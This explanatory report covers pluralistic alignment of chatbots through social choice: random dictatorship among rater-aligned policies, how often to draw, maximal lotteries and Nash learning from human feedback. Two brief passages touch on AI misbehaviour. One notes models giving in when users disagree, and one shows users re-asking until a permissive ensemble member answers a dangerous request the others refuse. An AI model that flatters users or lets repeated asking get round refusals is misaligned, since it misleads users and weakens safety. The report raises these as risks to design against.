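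The same is true in some larger models. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's known features. One comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest total utility, but not to learn how much utilities vary between people. Two comparisons per person, or one that also records how strong the preference is, are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences.

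A chatbot that writes its own responses has too many possible answers for raters to choose a favourite from a full list. The provider would have to learn each rater's preferences well enough to train a policy on them, which requires knowing who gave each rating and having enough ratings from each person. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) tested ensembles whose members were tied to particular raters. On two datasets, one about abusive conversations and one about hate speech related to Brexit, these ensembles came closest to the raters' judgments on one measure. They did worse on a dataset with only three raters and on one where 670 raters had contributed very unevenly, which left many members with too little data to learn from.

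More comparisons may not fully determine what even one person wants. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, question whether people can always choose decisively between two options, and whether such choices are enough to show how they want an automated system to behave. Someone may care about both honesty towards an employer and their own security, with no settled way to trade one against the other. Asking this person for a single favourite records only one of these priorities.

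## How often to draw, and replacing the draw with one model

A provider with an ensemble and a set of weights has to decide how often to draw. It could draw one policy for everybody, one for each user, one for each conversation or one for each query. In the job-search example, one policy always recommends A (tell the employer now), another B (wait until resigning) and the third C (wait for an offer), with weights of 45%, 35% and 20% respectively. Under all four arrangements, a user who prefers B has a 35% chance of getting it on any given query, but their experience over many queries can be very different.

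### The same average with a different spread

Suppose 1,000 users each send 100 unrelated queries, split evenly across ten conversations. The policy that favours B answers 35 of a user's queries on average, no matter how often the provider draws. The standard deviation measures how far the actual number typically is from that average.

| One draw for each | Standard deviation, one user's 100 answers | Standard deviation, share of all 100,000 answers |
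|---|---|---|
| Population | 47.7 answers | 47.7 percentage points |
| User | 47.7 answers | 1.5 points |
| Conversation | 15.1 answers | 0.5 points |
| Query | 4.8 answers | 0.15 points |

With a draw for each query, about 95% of users get this policy between 26 and 44 times. With a draw for each user, about 350 people always get it and 650 never do. The population as a whole still receives nearly the right mix, so a provider can't judge a system's pluralism from its total output alone. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes this point about pluralistic alignment in general, and adds that models may give in when a user disagrees with them. If every policy in an ensemble gave in, the draw would hardly matter to users who state their opinion.

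Companies face a similar choice in A/B tests, which try product changes on randomly chosen groups. Kohavi, Tang and Xu note in *Choosing a Randomization Unit* (2020) that the choice affects both users' experience and what the company can measure. According to *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021), most tests randomize by user. Tests of business software often randomize by customer contract, because colleagues need the same features. A website that can't recognize its visitors may have to randomize by page view or request. A chatbot that people can use without logging in would have the same difficulty with per-user draws.

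*Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) compares tests that keep the same users throughout with tests that redraw them every day. With daily redrawing, the variance of the result is inversely proportional to the number of days. With fixed users, it never approaches zero if each person's behaviour is correlated from day to day. Redrawing similarly reduces the variation in the mix of policies each user gets from an ensemble. After 10,000 queries with a fresh draw each time, the share of a user's answers that come from the policy favouring B is typically within half a percentage point of 35%, whereas with one draw per user it is still either 0 or 100%.

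Halpern and colleagues consider frequent draws especially valuable for creative work, since a writer who was always given the same policy would keep getting the same kind of story. But redrawing can make a product worse to use, and *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* considers redrawing only where that is not a concern.

### When answers depend on each other

The averages are equal only if each answer's value is independent of the other answers, which isn't true in many conversations. Someone might ask when to tell their employer and then ask for a plan for the coming month, and the advice may be useful only if both replies reflect the same view. A per-conversation draw guarantees this. With per-query draws, both replies come from the same policy with probability 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20², or 36.5%. A user who needs both replies to favour B gets them 35% of the time with a per-conversation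 draw and only about 12% of the time with per-query draws. The chance that ten per-query draws all pick the same policy is below 0.04%.

Offer-Westort and Dimmery (2021) studied this problem in *Designing Multi-Arm Experiments for Global Average Treatment Effects Under Partial Interference*, using tests of Facebook's video player. Videos in the same session share the user's bandwidth, so the settings for one video affect the others. In a simplified example, two new settings improve playback by 0.5 and 0.75 units when each is used for a whole session. If each session mixes the old setting and the two new ones equally, the measured improvements are 0.4 and 0.85. A provider that compared its policies using per-query draws could get similarly misleading results, because it would measure each policy's performance in mixed conversations rather than alone.

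Mixing can also help. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, tested random draws on users of Chai, a platform where people chat with bots for entertainment. Some groups talked to one model throughout. For another group, the system picked one of three small models with equal probability at every turn, and each model read the whole conversation, including the other models' replies. This blend kept users more engaged than any of the three models alone, and more than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5.

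If each reply had contributed separately to engagement, the blend would only have matched the average of its members. Either the replies must have influenced one another or users must have enjoyed the variety. But engagement here meant how much people used the chatbot and whether they came back, so the result doesn't show whether mixing policies improves advice.

### Asking again

When a policy is drawn separately for each query, a policy's weight is its chance of answering any one query. A user who asks 20 queries has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of getting at least one answer from a policy with a weight of 5%. With 50 queries, the chance is about 92%.

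This matters most if one policy answers a dangerous request that all the others refuse. A persistent user may need only one success, so the ensemble's most permissive member affects safety much more than in proportion to its weight. Cutting its weight to 1% only delays the problem, since the policy would still have a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws. The provider therefore has to make sure every policy is acceptable on its own, for instance by applying the same refusal rules before any draw.

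Repeated asking also shifts the lottery's benefits toward patient users, who can in effect choose their own policy, and away from those who accept the first draw. A user who prefers B and keeps requesting new answers gets one from B within three tries about 73% of the time.

The provider could prevent this by remembering one draw per user, or reduce the role of luck by using the policies in a fixed rotation. For example, it could use the policy for A in nine of every 20 queries, the one for B in seven and the one for C in four.

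| Method | Answers favouring B in a user's 100 queries | Chance of meeting a 5% policy in 20 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw each time | 35 on average, standard deviation 4.8 | 64% |
| Draw remembered per user | 0 or 100 | 5% |
| Fixed rotation | Exactly 35 | 100% |

A rotation gives every regular user the promised shares, and raters still have no reason to lie if each rater's report governs a fixed share of the queries. But a user who knows the order could send trivial queries until their preferred policy comes up, then ask the question that matters. The provider would also have to start each user at a random point in the cycle, or every new user's first query would go to the same policy.

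It is easy to keep the same draw for each user. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) explains that a system for large product tests must assign users quickly, give returning users the same version, and keep its assignments in different tests independent. A hash function can do this by converting a user's identifier into a number that looks random but is always the same for that user. But anyone who can open 20 accounts again has a 64% chance of reaching the 5% policy.

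A chatbot could also hash the user and the topic together, so that career advice stays consistent while diet advice comes from a separate draw. Or it could draw once for each question. *Measuring service level learning effects in search via query randomized experiments* describes Amazon tests that randomize by search query. Drawing by question would stop people from getting a new draw by resending the same question to a chatbot, though they could still get one by rewording it.

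### Replacing an ensemble with one model

Storing and running a separate policy for every rater would take a lot of memory and compute. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied a setting where each query has two candidate responses and a person's utility from a response is a weighted sum of its features. They proved that in this setting, one model can give every person the same expected welfare as a random dictatorship would.

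In this example, two raters are equally likely to be drawn. Rater 1 gives candour a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of −1, while rater 2 gives candour −1 and brevity 2. Three queries are equally common, and each has two responses. Where the two responses differ on a feature, they differ by one unit.

| Query | What the first response has more of | Rater 1 prefers | Rater 2 prefers | Chance of first response, random dictatorship | Chance of first response, single model |
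|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Candour | First | Second | 50% | 68% |
| 2 | Brevity | Second | First | 50% | 68% |
| 3 | Both | First | First | 100% | 82% |

We can find the single model in three steps.

1. Calculate each policy's impact, which is the average over queries of (chance of the first response − 1/2) × (difference in features). Rater 1's ideal policy has an impact of 1/3 on candour and 0 on brevity. Rater 2's has an impact of 0 on candour and 1/3 on brevity.
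2. Average the impacts. Compared with a coin toss, rater 1 gains 2 × 1/3 − 1 × 0 = 2/3 from their own policy and loses 1/3 from rater 2's, for an average gain of 1/6. The average impact, 1/6 on each feature, gives the same result, since 2 × 1/6 − 1 × 1/6 = 1/6. Welfare is linear in impact, so averaging the impacts also averages everybody's welfare.
3. Find a model with the average impact. The model gives each feature a weight of its own, scores the two responses and chooses between them with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Here a weight of about 0.76 on both features produces the right impact, and the last column shows the resulting choices.

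Step 3 relies on two results that Wojtowicz and colleagues prove. The set of possible impacts is convex, which means that it contains every average of its points, and each impact inside the set comes from exactly one model, if we ignore differences in weights that never affect a choice. The random dictatorship's average impact therefore comes from a single model, unless it lies on the edge of the set. An impact on the edge requires complete certainty on some queries, as when all raters agree about everything. A model of this kind never chooses with complete certainty, so it can get as close to such an impact as the provider likes but never reach it.

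Because welfare is linear, raters also have the same incentives whether a random dictatorship draws a person once or for each query. Both versions have the same expected impact, so honest reporting is optimal in both.

The single model matches the draw in each rater's expected welfare but not in its answers. Both raters prefer the first response to query 3, yet the model gives the other response 18% of the time. Replacing the draw can therefore lose ex post efficiency on individual queries, which random dictatorship never does. Rater 1 gains more from the extra candour on query 1 than they lose from the unwanted brevity on query 2, and the difference exactly offsets their loss on query 3. The same is true of rater 2 with the features reversed. Richer features would let the model match the draw more closely on each query.

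Replacing the ensemble with one model doesn't stop users from asking again, since the model makes a new random choice each time. The provider also has to preserve that randomness. If it made the model always give the more probable response, a response that should appear 65% of the time would appear every time.

### Whole conversations

An older, more general version of this result applies to Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. In each state, a policy picks an action, which earns a reward and affects the next state. For a chatbot, the state could be the conversation so far and the action the next reply.

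Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, define a mixed policy as one that draws a policy at the start and follows it from then on. They cite a 2008 theorem by Syed, Bowling and Schapire, which shows how to build a single stochastic policy with the same expected value. In each state, the single policy picks an action with probability

(how often the mixture takes that action in that state) / (how often the mixture is in that state).

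These frequencies make up the policy's occupancy measure, which gives later steps less weight if the model discounts future rewards. The expected return is the sum of frequency times reward over all states and actions, so it is linear in the occupancy measure, just as welfare is linear in impact.

The frequencies matter because a policy's choices affect which states it reaches. Suppose two policies have equal weight, and a user asks whether to tell their employer about a job search. One policy always recommends it, and the other does so a quarter of the time. Users who get this recommendation then ask how to do it, and the first policy suggests a meeting while the second suggests an email. The first policy accounts for 80% of the conversations that reach this follow-up question (0.5 out of 0.625). A single policy that replaces the draw should therefore recommend telling the employer 62.5%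 of the time and then suggest a meeting 80% of the time. Averaging the two policies' choices at the second step would give 50%, which is too low. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) warns more generally that a policy's value is usually not linear in its action probabilities, so one has to average the occupancy measures instead.

A single policy can even keep a conversation consistent if its state includes everything said so far. After a reply that recommends A, the formula gives all the weight to the policy that favours A, because neither of the others could have produced that reply. Providers couldn't calculate the formula for every possible conversation, but they could train one model to imitate a sample of conversations from the ensemble, with some error.

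In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) use occupancy measures to choose a collective policy for people with different reward functions. They point out that adding up the rewards is unreliable, because doubling one person's reward function can change the result even though it doesn't change what that person wants. A mixture of people's favourite policies avoids this problem if the weights are fixed in advance, since rescaling a reward function doesn't change which policy is best for it.

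The equivalence also holds in reverse. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) proves that any stochastic policy whose choices depend only on the current state and step has the same occupancy measure as an initial draw among deterministic policies. Every chatbot that samples its replies can therefore be seen as a lottery over policies, although those policies need not represent anybody's view. An ensemble's practical advantage is that the provider can inspect, remove or reweight each member separately.

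### Whether ordinary training already produces a lottery

Ordinary training on pooled ratings can produce a model like this without any ensemble, because the fitted model has the same impact as copying a random rater each time, for the same mix of queries. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive this equality from how the model is fitted. When a model fits the ratings as well as possible, its predicted chance of choosing the first response, multiplied by the difference in features and averaged over all queries, equals the observed share of raters choosing that response, multiplied and averaged in the same way. Subtracting one half from both the chance and the share turns these averages into the impacts of the model and of copying a random rater.

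If raters choose without noise and each supplies the same share of the ratings on every query, copying a random rater amounts to random dictatorship. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which would shift the result somewhat.

This need not conflict with Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof that pooled training ranks answers by their Borda scores, because both results can hold for the same reward model, used in different ways. In the job-search example, choosing between two answers with the reward model's Bradley–Terry probabilities comes close to matching the raters' shares.

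| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Chance that the model picks it |
|---|---|---|
| C or A | 55% | 53% |
| C or B | 65% | 67% |
| A or B | 65% | 63% |

If the system draws two of the three answers at random and the model chooses between them in this way, each answer wins with probability proportional to its Borda score. This lottery is truthful and gives C a 40% chance. But if the developer trains a policy to maximize reward over all three answers, the policy approaches the ordinary Borda rule, which always picks C.

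Developers usually optimize the policy, so the result of Wojtowicz and colleagues doesn't mean that commercial chatbots already give each view its proper share. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues note that fine-tuning can narrow a model's behaviour even when the reward supports a broader range of responses. They mention methods that limit how strongly training optimizes the policy for the reward. If the three answers started out equally likely and the training strength β were 1 instead of 10, C's probability would be about 42%, A's 37% and B's 21%. But these numbers depend on the starting policy, and weaker training moves the result towards that policy rather than towards the raters' views.

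### What providers do now

No major provider appears to have announced a chatbot that draws at random among policies aligned to different views. Many use several models behind one product, but they choose between them for other reasons. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT's GPT-5 system used a router to switch to a model with deeper reasoning when a query seemed to need it. A month later, Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, on a test of safety routing that could switch models for a single message if the conversation became sensitive or emotional. Turley said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

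OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show that which model a user gets now depends largely on the subscription, the reasoning level and the user's selection. In October 2026, for example, most paid plans received GPT-6 Sol in the chat tab, while free accounts and the paid Go plan received GPT-6 Luna. The Decoder reported that automatic switching between ChatGPT's faster model and its reasoning model had become optional. Many users had found the router opaque, and some suspected OpenAI of quietly sending expensive requests to cheaper models.

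Product tests assign people at random, but the company usually intends to pick one version for everyone afterwards, as Facebook did with its video player. The Chai experiment comes closest to a per-query draw, since it used a randomly chosen model for each reply to real users. But its three models had equal weights, and the aim was to keep people chatting rather than to represent their disagreements.

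## The cost of ignoring compromise, and maximal lotteries

Random dictatorship uses only each rater's favourite, so it gives no weight to a second choice, however good. In the job-search example, 80 of the 100 raters put C (wait for an offer) second, but C is chosen with a probability of only 20%, because only 20 raters put it first.

### When everyone would prefer the compromise

Suppose the middle answer has value u = 0.8. The table compares random dictatorship with always choosing C and with two other truthful lotteries, Gibbard's random-pair rule and the lottery with probabilities proportional to Borda scores.

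| Rule | Chances of A, B and C | A's 45 supporters expect | B's 35 expect | C's 20 expect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 45%, 35%, 20% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 56.5 |
| Proportional to Borda scores | 37%, 23%, 40% | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 64.1 |
| Random pair | 33%, 0%, 67% | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 76.3 |
| C for certain | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 84.0 |

All 100 raters do better with C for certain than with random dictatorship. B's supporters would accept C in place of the draw whenever u is above 0.4375, but unanimity requires u above 0.5625 because A's supporters have the best odds in the draw and give up the most.

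The two truthful rules in the middle rows also beat random dictatorship for every group, so the loss comes from requiring ex post efficiency as well as truthfulness. Only random dictatorships meet both requirements. Here, requiring ex post efficiency helps nobody, because each of the three answers is somebody's favourite and so it rules out none of them.

Random dictatorship is still efficient when judged on rankings alone, meaning that no other lottery stochastically dominates it for every rater. A dominating lottery would have to give each rater's favourite at least as much probability, but random dictatorship already puts all its probability on favourites, so one favourite can gain only if another loses. If u were 0.1, for example, A's supporters would expect 0.47 from the draw but only 0.1 from C.

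Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, compare lotteries using rankings rather than utilities. In their model, a rater prefers one lottery to another if a draw from the first is more likely to beat an independent draw from the second than to lose to it. By this standard, random dictatorship can be inefficient. In the job-search example, a lottery that gives A with probability 2/13 and C with probability 11/13 is equally likely to produce a better or a worse answer than random dictatorship for A's supporters and for B's supporters (38% each way). For C's supporters, it does better 73% of the time and worse 3% of the time.

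This way of comparing lotteries ignores how much better or worse one answer is than another. It can also be inconsistent, since a rater may be indifferent between lotteries 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3, yet prefer 1 to 3.

### What truthful methods can lose

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a method that ignores compromise can lose almost all of the value available to raters. For example, k raters might each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them, and the same second choice, worth just under 1, with every other answer worth almost nothing. The shared second choice would give a total of nearly k, while any one rater's favourite would give about 1. A method that always follows one rater would therefore get about 1/k of the best total, or 1% with 100 raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best total.

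For methods that randomize, the proof assumes that every truthful rule is a mixture of dictatorships and duples. A duple can select only one of two answers fixed in advance. Dictatorships never select a second choice, but duples might, so the proof uses K possible compromises and puts a different one in second place in each of K versions of the case. Because each duple covers only two answers, at least one of the possible compromises gets a probability of at most 2/K from the duples, which becomes negligible as K grows.

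The assumption is narrower than Gibbard's theorem, which also allows rules that sometimes pick the drawn rater's second choice. With 100 raters, a rule that picks the drawn rater's favourite with probability two thirds and their second choice with probability one third would get a total of about 34 in the case above, instead of 1.

The conclusion still holds for rules that use only rankings and treat all answers alike. If each rater has two favourites of their own, ranks the shared compromise third, and values all three at nearly 1, the rule just described never selects the compromise. A rule that also favours third place fails if the compromise is ranked fourth, and no rule can give a large probability to every place on a long list.

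If no utility is negative, random dictatorship with equal weights always gives an expected total utility of at least 1/k of the highest total for any answer.

- If the draw picks a particular rater, that rater gets their favourite, which is worth at least as much to them as x.
- Everybody else gets at least 0.
- Each rater has a 1/k chance of being drawn, so the expected total is at least 1/k times the sum of what x is worth to each of them.

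The worst case requires every rater to have a different favourite. When many raters share a favourite, drawing any one of them satisfies the whole group. By the same argument, random dictatorship gets at least a fraction of the best total equal to the smallest group's share of raters, which is 20% in the job-search example. At u = 0.8 it gets 67%.

### Measuring gains from a coin toss

A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total utility to the total the rule delivers. When no utilities are negative, an equally weighted random dictatorship has a distortion of k. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship's distortion is unbounded in their two-response setting, where a policy's value is its gain over a coin toss. For any choice of weights, random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total gain, depending on the raters.

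An example with two raters shows why. Rater 1 likes candour (weight 1.1) and brevity (0.9). Rater 2 dislikes both candour (−0.9) and brevity (−1.1). In half of the queries the two responses differ by one unit of candour, and in the other half by one unit of brevity.

| Policy | Rater 1's gain | Rater 2's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always candid, always brief (rater 1's ideal) | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Never candid, never brief (rater 2's ideal) | −0.50 | 0.50 |
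| Random dictatorship with equal weights | 0 | 0 |
| Always candid, never brief | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last policy gives each rater what they want on the feature that matters slightly more to them. Random dictatorship never picks this policy, so it achieves none of the available gain. Changing the weights only moves utility from one rater to the other, so the total stays at 0.

The two results are consistent because they use different zero points. If we measure each rater's utility from their worst policy instead of from a coin toss, every number in the table rises by 0.5. Random dictatorship then gives each rater 0.5 and the trade gives them 0.55, so random dictatorship achieves 91% of the best total, well above the guaranteed half. Each rater loses 0.05 on either scale, which is about 9% of the trade's value when measured from the worst policy and all of it when measured from a coin toss.

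According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, the worst cases arise when a small group cares intensely about something that a large majority mildly opposes. The draw usually follows the majority, and the small group loses far more than the majority gains. They also prove that the loss is small if all raters' weights are close to the average.

### Losses on four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the loss using real choices from four settings. People had chosen which patient should get a kidney, which organization should receive donated food, which of two chatbot responses was better, and whom to save in a trolley problem. The researchers estimated each person's weights from their choices, then compared an equally weighted random dictatorship with the policy that maximizes total utility.

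| Choices about | Average gap between majority and minority | Share of the best gain lost | Accuracy of estimated weights on unseen choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 66 points | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot responses | 60 points | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Donated food | 52 points | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% | 60.1% |

Random dictatorship kept between 58% and 84% of the gain over a coin toss, far above the theoretical worst case. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features were good and differed in how much they cared.

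Random dictatorship loses more as majorities shrink. If everyone felt equally strongly and every query split people 80 to 20, it would keep 60% of the gain from majority rule. The chatbot data have the same average split, but random dictatorship kept 74%, presumably in part because the splits vary and it loses little on the most lopsided queries.

The trolley estimates predicted unseen choices only slightly better than chance. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore be estimation error, which would make the draw look worse than it is. The food data come from only 19 people, compared with 2,387 for the chatbot data.

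These figures measure the loss from sometimes following minorities and from missing trades between features. They do not measure what a provider loses by ignoring a third response that most people rank second, because every query had just two responses.

### The margin game

A maximal lottery uses majority comparisons instead of favourites. Imagine a game in which two players each secretly name an answer. A player wins one point for every rater who prefers their answer and loses one for every rater who prefers the opponent's. In the job-search example, the player in the left column scores as follows.

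| Player's answer | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +30 | −10 |
| B | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| C | +10 | +30 | 0 |

A maximal lottery randomizes so that it never loses on average, whatever the opponent names. Only naming C every time meets this condition, because a lottery that sometimes names A or B loses on average to C. Likewise, whenever there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery selects it with certainty.

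Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery always exists (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015, *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*). It is almost always unique, and linear programming can find it efficiently.

If majorities form a cycle, the lottery has to randomize. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each answer's probability is then proportional to the margin between the other two. If all three margins are equal, each answer has a probability of one third.

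Brandl and colleagues point out that random dictatorship randomizes in almost every election, whereas maximal lotteries do so only when no answer beats all the others. They cite simulations with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with 50. Cycles may therefore be common among the many responses a chatbot could give. But in simulations with up to 30 options, maximal lotteries gave positive probability to fewer than four options on average. A provider using maximal lotteries would often need just one policy. For the job-search question, that policy would always recommend C, so B's 35 supporters would never see their answer.

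Maximal lotteries also handle near-duplicates well. Suppose the chatbot has a second, slightly worse wording of A, which every rater ranks just below the original. With four answers to rank, A's Borda score is 210 and C's is 175, so the Borda rule switches from C to A. The maximal lottery still selects C, which beats both wordings by 55 to 45. Random dictatorship's probabilities also stay the same.

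Brandl and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting rule that meets two consistency conditions and some basic technical requirements. The first condition is that if two separate groups of voters would each accept the same lottery, the combined group must accept it too. The second is that adding variants of one option must not affect the probabilities of the other options, and the variants must divide their combined probability as they would if people voted on them alone. Random dictatorship meets the first condition but not all of the second.

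### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model has too many possible responses for a provider to write out the table of margins, so Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy to play a version of the game. Two policies each respond to a prompt, and the first policy's payoff is the probability that a random rater prefers its response. The goal is a policy whose lowest payoff across all opponents is as high as possible.

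*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proved that the solution is a maximal lottery if indifferent raters choose each response with equal probability. The payoff is then 1/2 + margin/(2 × number of raters), so maximizing it also maximizes the margin. For example, C's ten-point margin over A gives a payoff of 55%.

They trained a model with Self-Play Preference Optimization, one of several methods in this family. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and each response's reward is the share of raters who prefer it to another response, averaged over the others. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely, and the process repeats. An ordinary reward model compares responses with a fixed set of candidates, so a response can score well by beating weak ones. In self-play, the model gradually stops producing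 weak responses, so a response can no longer score well by beating them.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, by asking for its favourite colour. For each test they generated 2,048 comparisons from a simulated population. In the first test, two out of five raters ranked red first, green second and blue last. The rest ranked blue first, red second and green last.

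| Simulated raters | Ordinary RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Three colours, with blue the majority's favourite | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same raters without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| A three-way cycle | Green every time | About one third each |

Red has a Borda score of 7 and blue has 6, because everyone ranks red above at least one of green and blue. Removing green, which nobody ranks first, takes away red's advantage. When the preferences formed a cycle, RLHF settled on an arbitrary colour.

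These experiments confirm the theory in a very simple setting, with one question and two or three one-word answers. The self-play method read the shares of raters directly from the data, and a tenth of each batch was a random mix of the colours to help with training. Both methods also ran without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, an RLHF policy ends up between the Borda winner and the starting model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues liken the starting model to a random dictatorship among the people who wrote its training text, weighted by how much each wrote.

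Red may be the better compromise, although Maura-Rivero and colleagues count its win as a failure. If a first choice is worth 1, a second choice u and a last choice 0, red gives the five raters a total of 2 + 3u and blue gives them 3, so red is better whenever u is above one third. A maximal lottery always picks the answer that a majority ranks first, even if the other raters rank it last and everyone would be fairly happy with a different answer. The Borda rule gives more weight to broad acceptability. Halpern and colleagues note that, according to critics, this favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

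### When the majority's choice is a poor compromise

Maximal lotteries can also lose to random dictatorship. The table shows total utility in the job-search example for different values of u.

| u | Best total | Random dictatorship | Maximal lottery (always C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47 (from A) | 39 | 28 |
| 0.3 | 51 (from A) | 44 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 60 (from C) | 49 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 84 (from C) | 56.5 | 84 |

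The maximal lottery is better only if u is above 0.3. The case behind the 1/k bound shows the same problem in an extreme form. With three or more raters, the shared second choice is the Condorcet winner, since all but one of them prefer it to any given favourite. The maximal lottery selects it whether it is worth 0.99 or 0.01. Each rater expects 1/k from random dictatorship, so everybody prefers random dictatorship if the compromise is worth less than that. The threshold is one third with three raters and 0.01 with 100.

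A maximal lottery based on exact rankings has unbounded distortion, even when no utilities are negative. The loss can be large even with only two answers. If 51 raters slightly prefer A and 49 strongly prefer B, the maximal lottery always selects A, while random dictatorship selects B 49% of the time.

Noisy choices can reduce this loss because they contain information about how strongly raters prefer an option. Suppose the 51 raters value A 0.1 units more than B, the 49 value B 1 unit more than A, and everyone chooses with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The first group then picks A 52% of the time, and the second picks B 73% of the time. A wins 40% of all comparisons, so Nash learning would select B.

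Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study such losses in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the paper as measuring how far an alignment method's total welfare can fall short of the best possible. Halpern and colleagues report in their survey that Nash learning achieves optimal welfare guarantees. An optimal guarantee can still allow a large loss, because it has to cover every population consistent with the comparisons.

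### Lying to a maximal lottery

Raters can manipulate a maximal lottery by creating a cycle. Suppose at least 16 of A's supporters in the job-search example falsely rank C last. B then beats C, while A still beats B by 30 votes and C still beats A by 10.

| A's supporters who rank C last | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | True utility for A's supporters if u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
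| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 5% | 24% | 71% | 0.40 |
| 21 | 23% | 19% | 58% | 0.52 |
| 30 | 43% | 14% | 43% | 0.64 |
| 45 | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.75 |

If all 45 lie, they get their favourite 60% of the time and their least favourite 10% of the time, so they gain unless u is above about 0.86. But lying can backfire if too few of them do it. If only 16 lie, B becomes much more likely than A. Under the Borda rule, 11 liars were enough to make A win outright.

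If majorities already form a cycle, a single rater can gain by misreporting their ranking. Brandt and colleagues give an example with five raters and three answers, labelled X, Y and Z here. Two raters report XYZ, two report YZX and one reports ZXY. The maximal lottery gives X 60%, Y 20% and Z 20%. If one of the raters whose true ranking is YZX reports ZXY instead, the lottery becomes X 20%, Y 20% and Z 60%. That rater's favourite is as likely as before, but 40 percentage points have moved from their last choice to their second. They are better off as long as they value their second choice more than their last.

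A weaker guarantee of truthfulness still holds. If honest reports make one answer certain, no single rater can lie to get a lottery that is more likely to give them a better answer than a worse one. A rater can still sometimes raise their expected utility by lying, because if the certain answer is nearly worthless to them, a small chance of their favourite can outweigh a larger chance of the worst answer. The guarantee also covers only one rater at a time, so it doesn't prevent 45 people from lying together.

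Under maximal lotteries, a rater who takes part is also at least as likely to get a better result as a worse one, compared with staying out. But taking part may make no difference. If another supporter of B joined the job-search raters, C would still be certain to win, whereas under random dictatorship B's chance would rise from 35% to 35.6%. Raters who care about the outcome therefore have a stronger reason to take part under random dictatorship.

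Brandt and colleagues proved that other rules can't avoid these trade-offs when there are at least four answers. To judge efficiency, truthfulness and participation, they assume that a rater prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give the better answer.

- No rule that always selects the Condorcet winner is truthful, at least with an odd number of voters from five upwards.
- No rule that treats all voters and all answers alike is both efficient and truthful, apart from possible exceptions with one, two, four or six voters.
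- No rule that treats all voters and all answers alike is efficient and also makes every voter better off for taking part whenever an improvement is possible.

With three answers, a rule can be both efficient and truthful by the same standard. Brandt and colleagues show this for a rule that selects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise chooses each answer with probability one third, with adjustments for tied majorities. In the job-search example, A's supporters could still create a cycle by lying together, but they would then get A and B equally often, so they would gain only if u were below one half.

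### Three rules compared

| Property | Borda rule | Random dictatorship | Maximal lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result in the job-search example | C | A 45%, B 35%, C 20% | C |
| Information needed | Average win rates | Each rater's favourite | Pairwise shares |
| Always selects a Condorcet winner | No | No | Yes |
| Can select an answer that everyone ranks below another | No | No | No |
| A single rater can gain by lying | Yes | No | Yes, for example in a cycle |
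| Effect of taking part | Never harmful, may change nothing | Helps unless the rater's favourite is already certain | Never more likely to hurt than help, may change nothing |
| A slightly worse copy of an answer can change the winner or the odds | Yes | No | No |
| Guaranteed share of the best total, with exact rankings and no negative utilities | None | 1/k with k equally weighted raters | None |

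## Fair shares among users

A rule can produce a high total and still leave a large group with nothing. If u is 0.3 in the job-search example, always answering A (tell the employer now) gives the 100 raters the highest possible total, 51, but the 35 supporters of B (wait until resigning) get zero from it. Whether this is unfair depends on what each person is entitled to, and there are several candidate standards:

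- Equal chance of being drawn: the system is equally likely to follow any rater's report.
- Proportional probability: each answer's probability equals the share of raters who like it best.
- Guaranteed share: like-minded raters who make up 35% of the pool expect at least 35% of the utility they would get from their favourite.
- The core: no group would do better by taking control of its proportional share of the probability, even if it got nothing from the rest.
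- Harm floor: nobody expects less than some minimum, such as what a blind choice among the answers would give them.
- Equal realized treatment: everyone who asks the same question gets the same answer.

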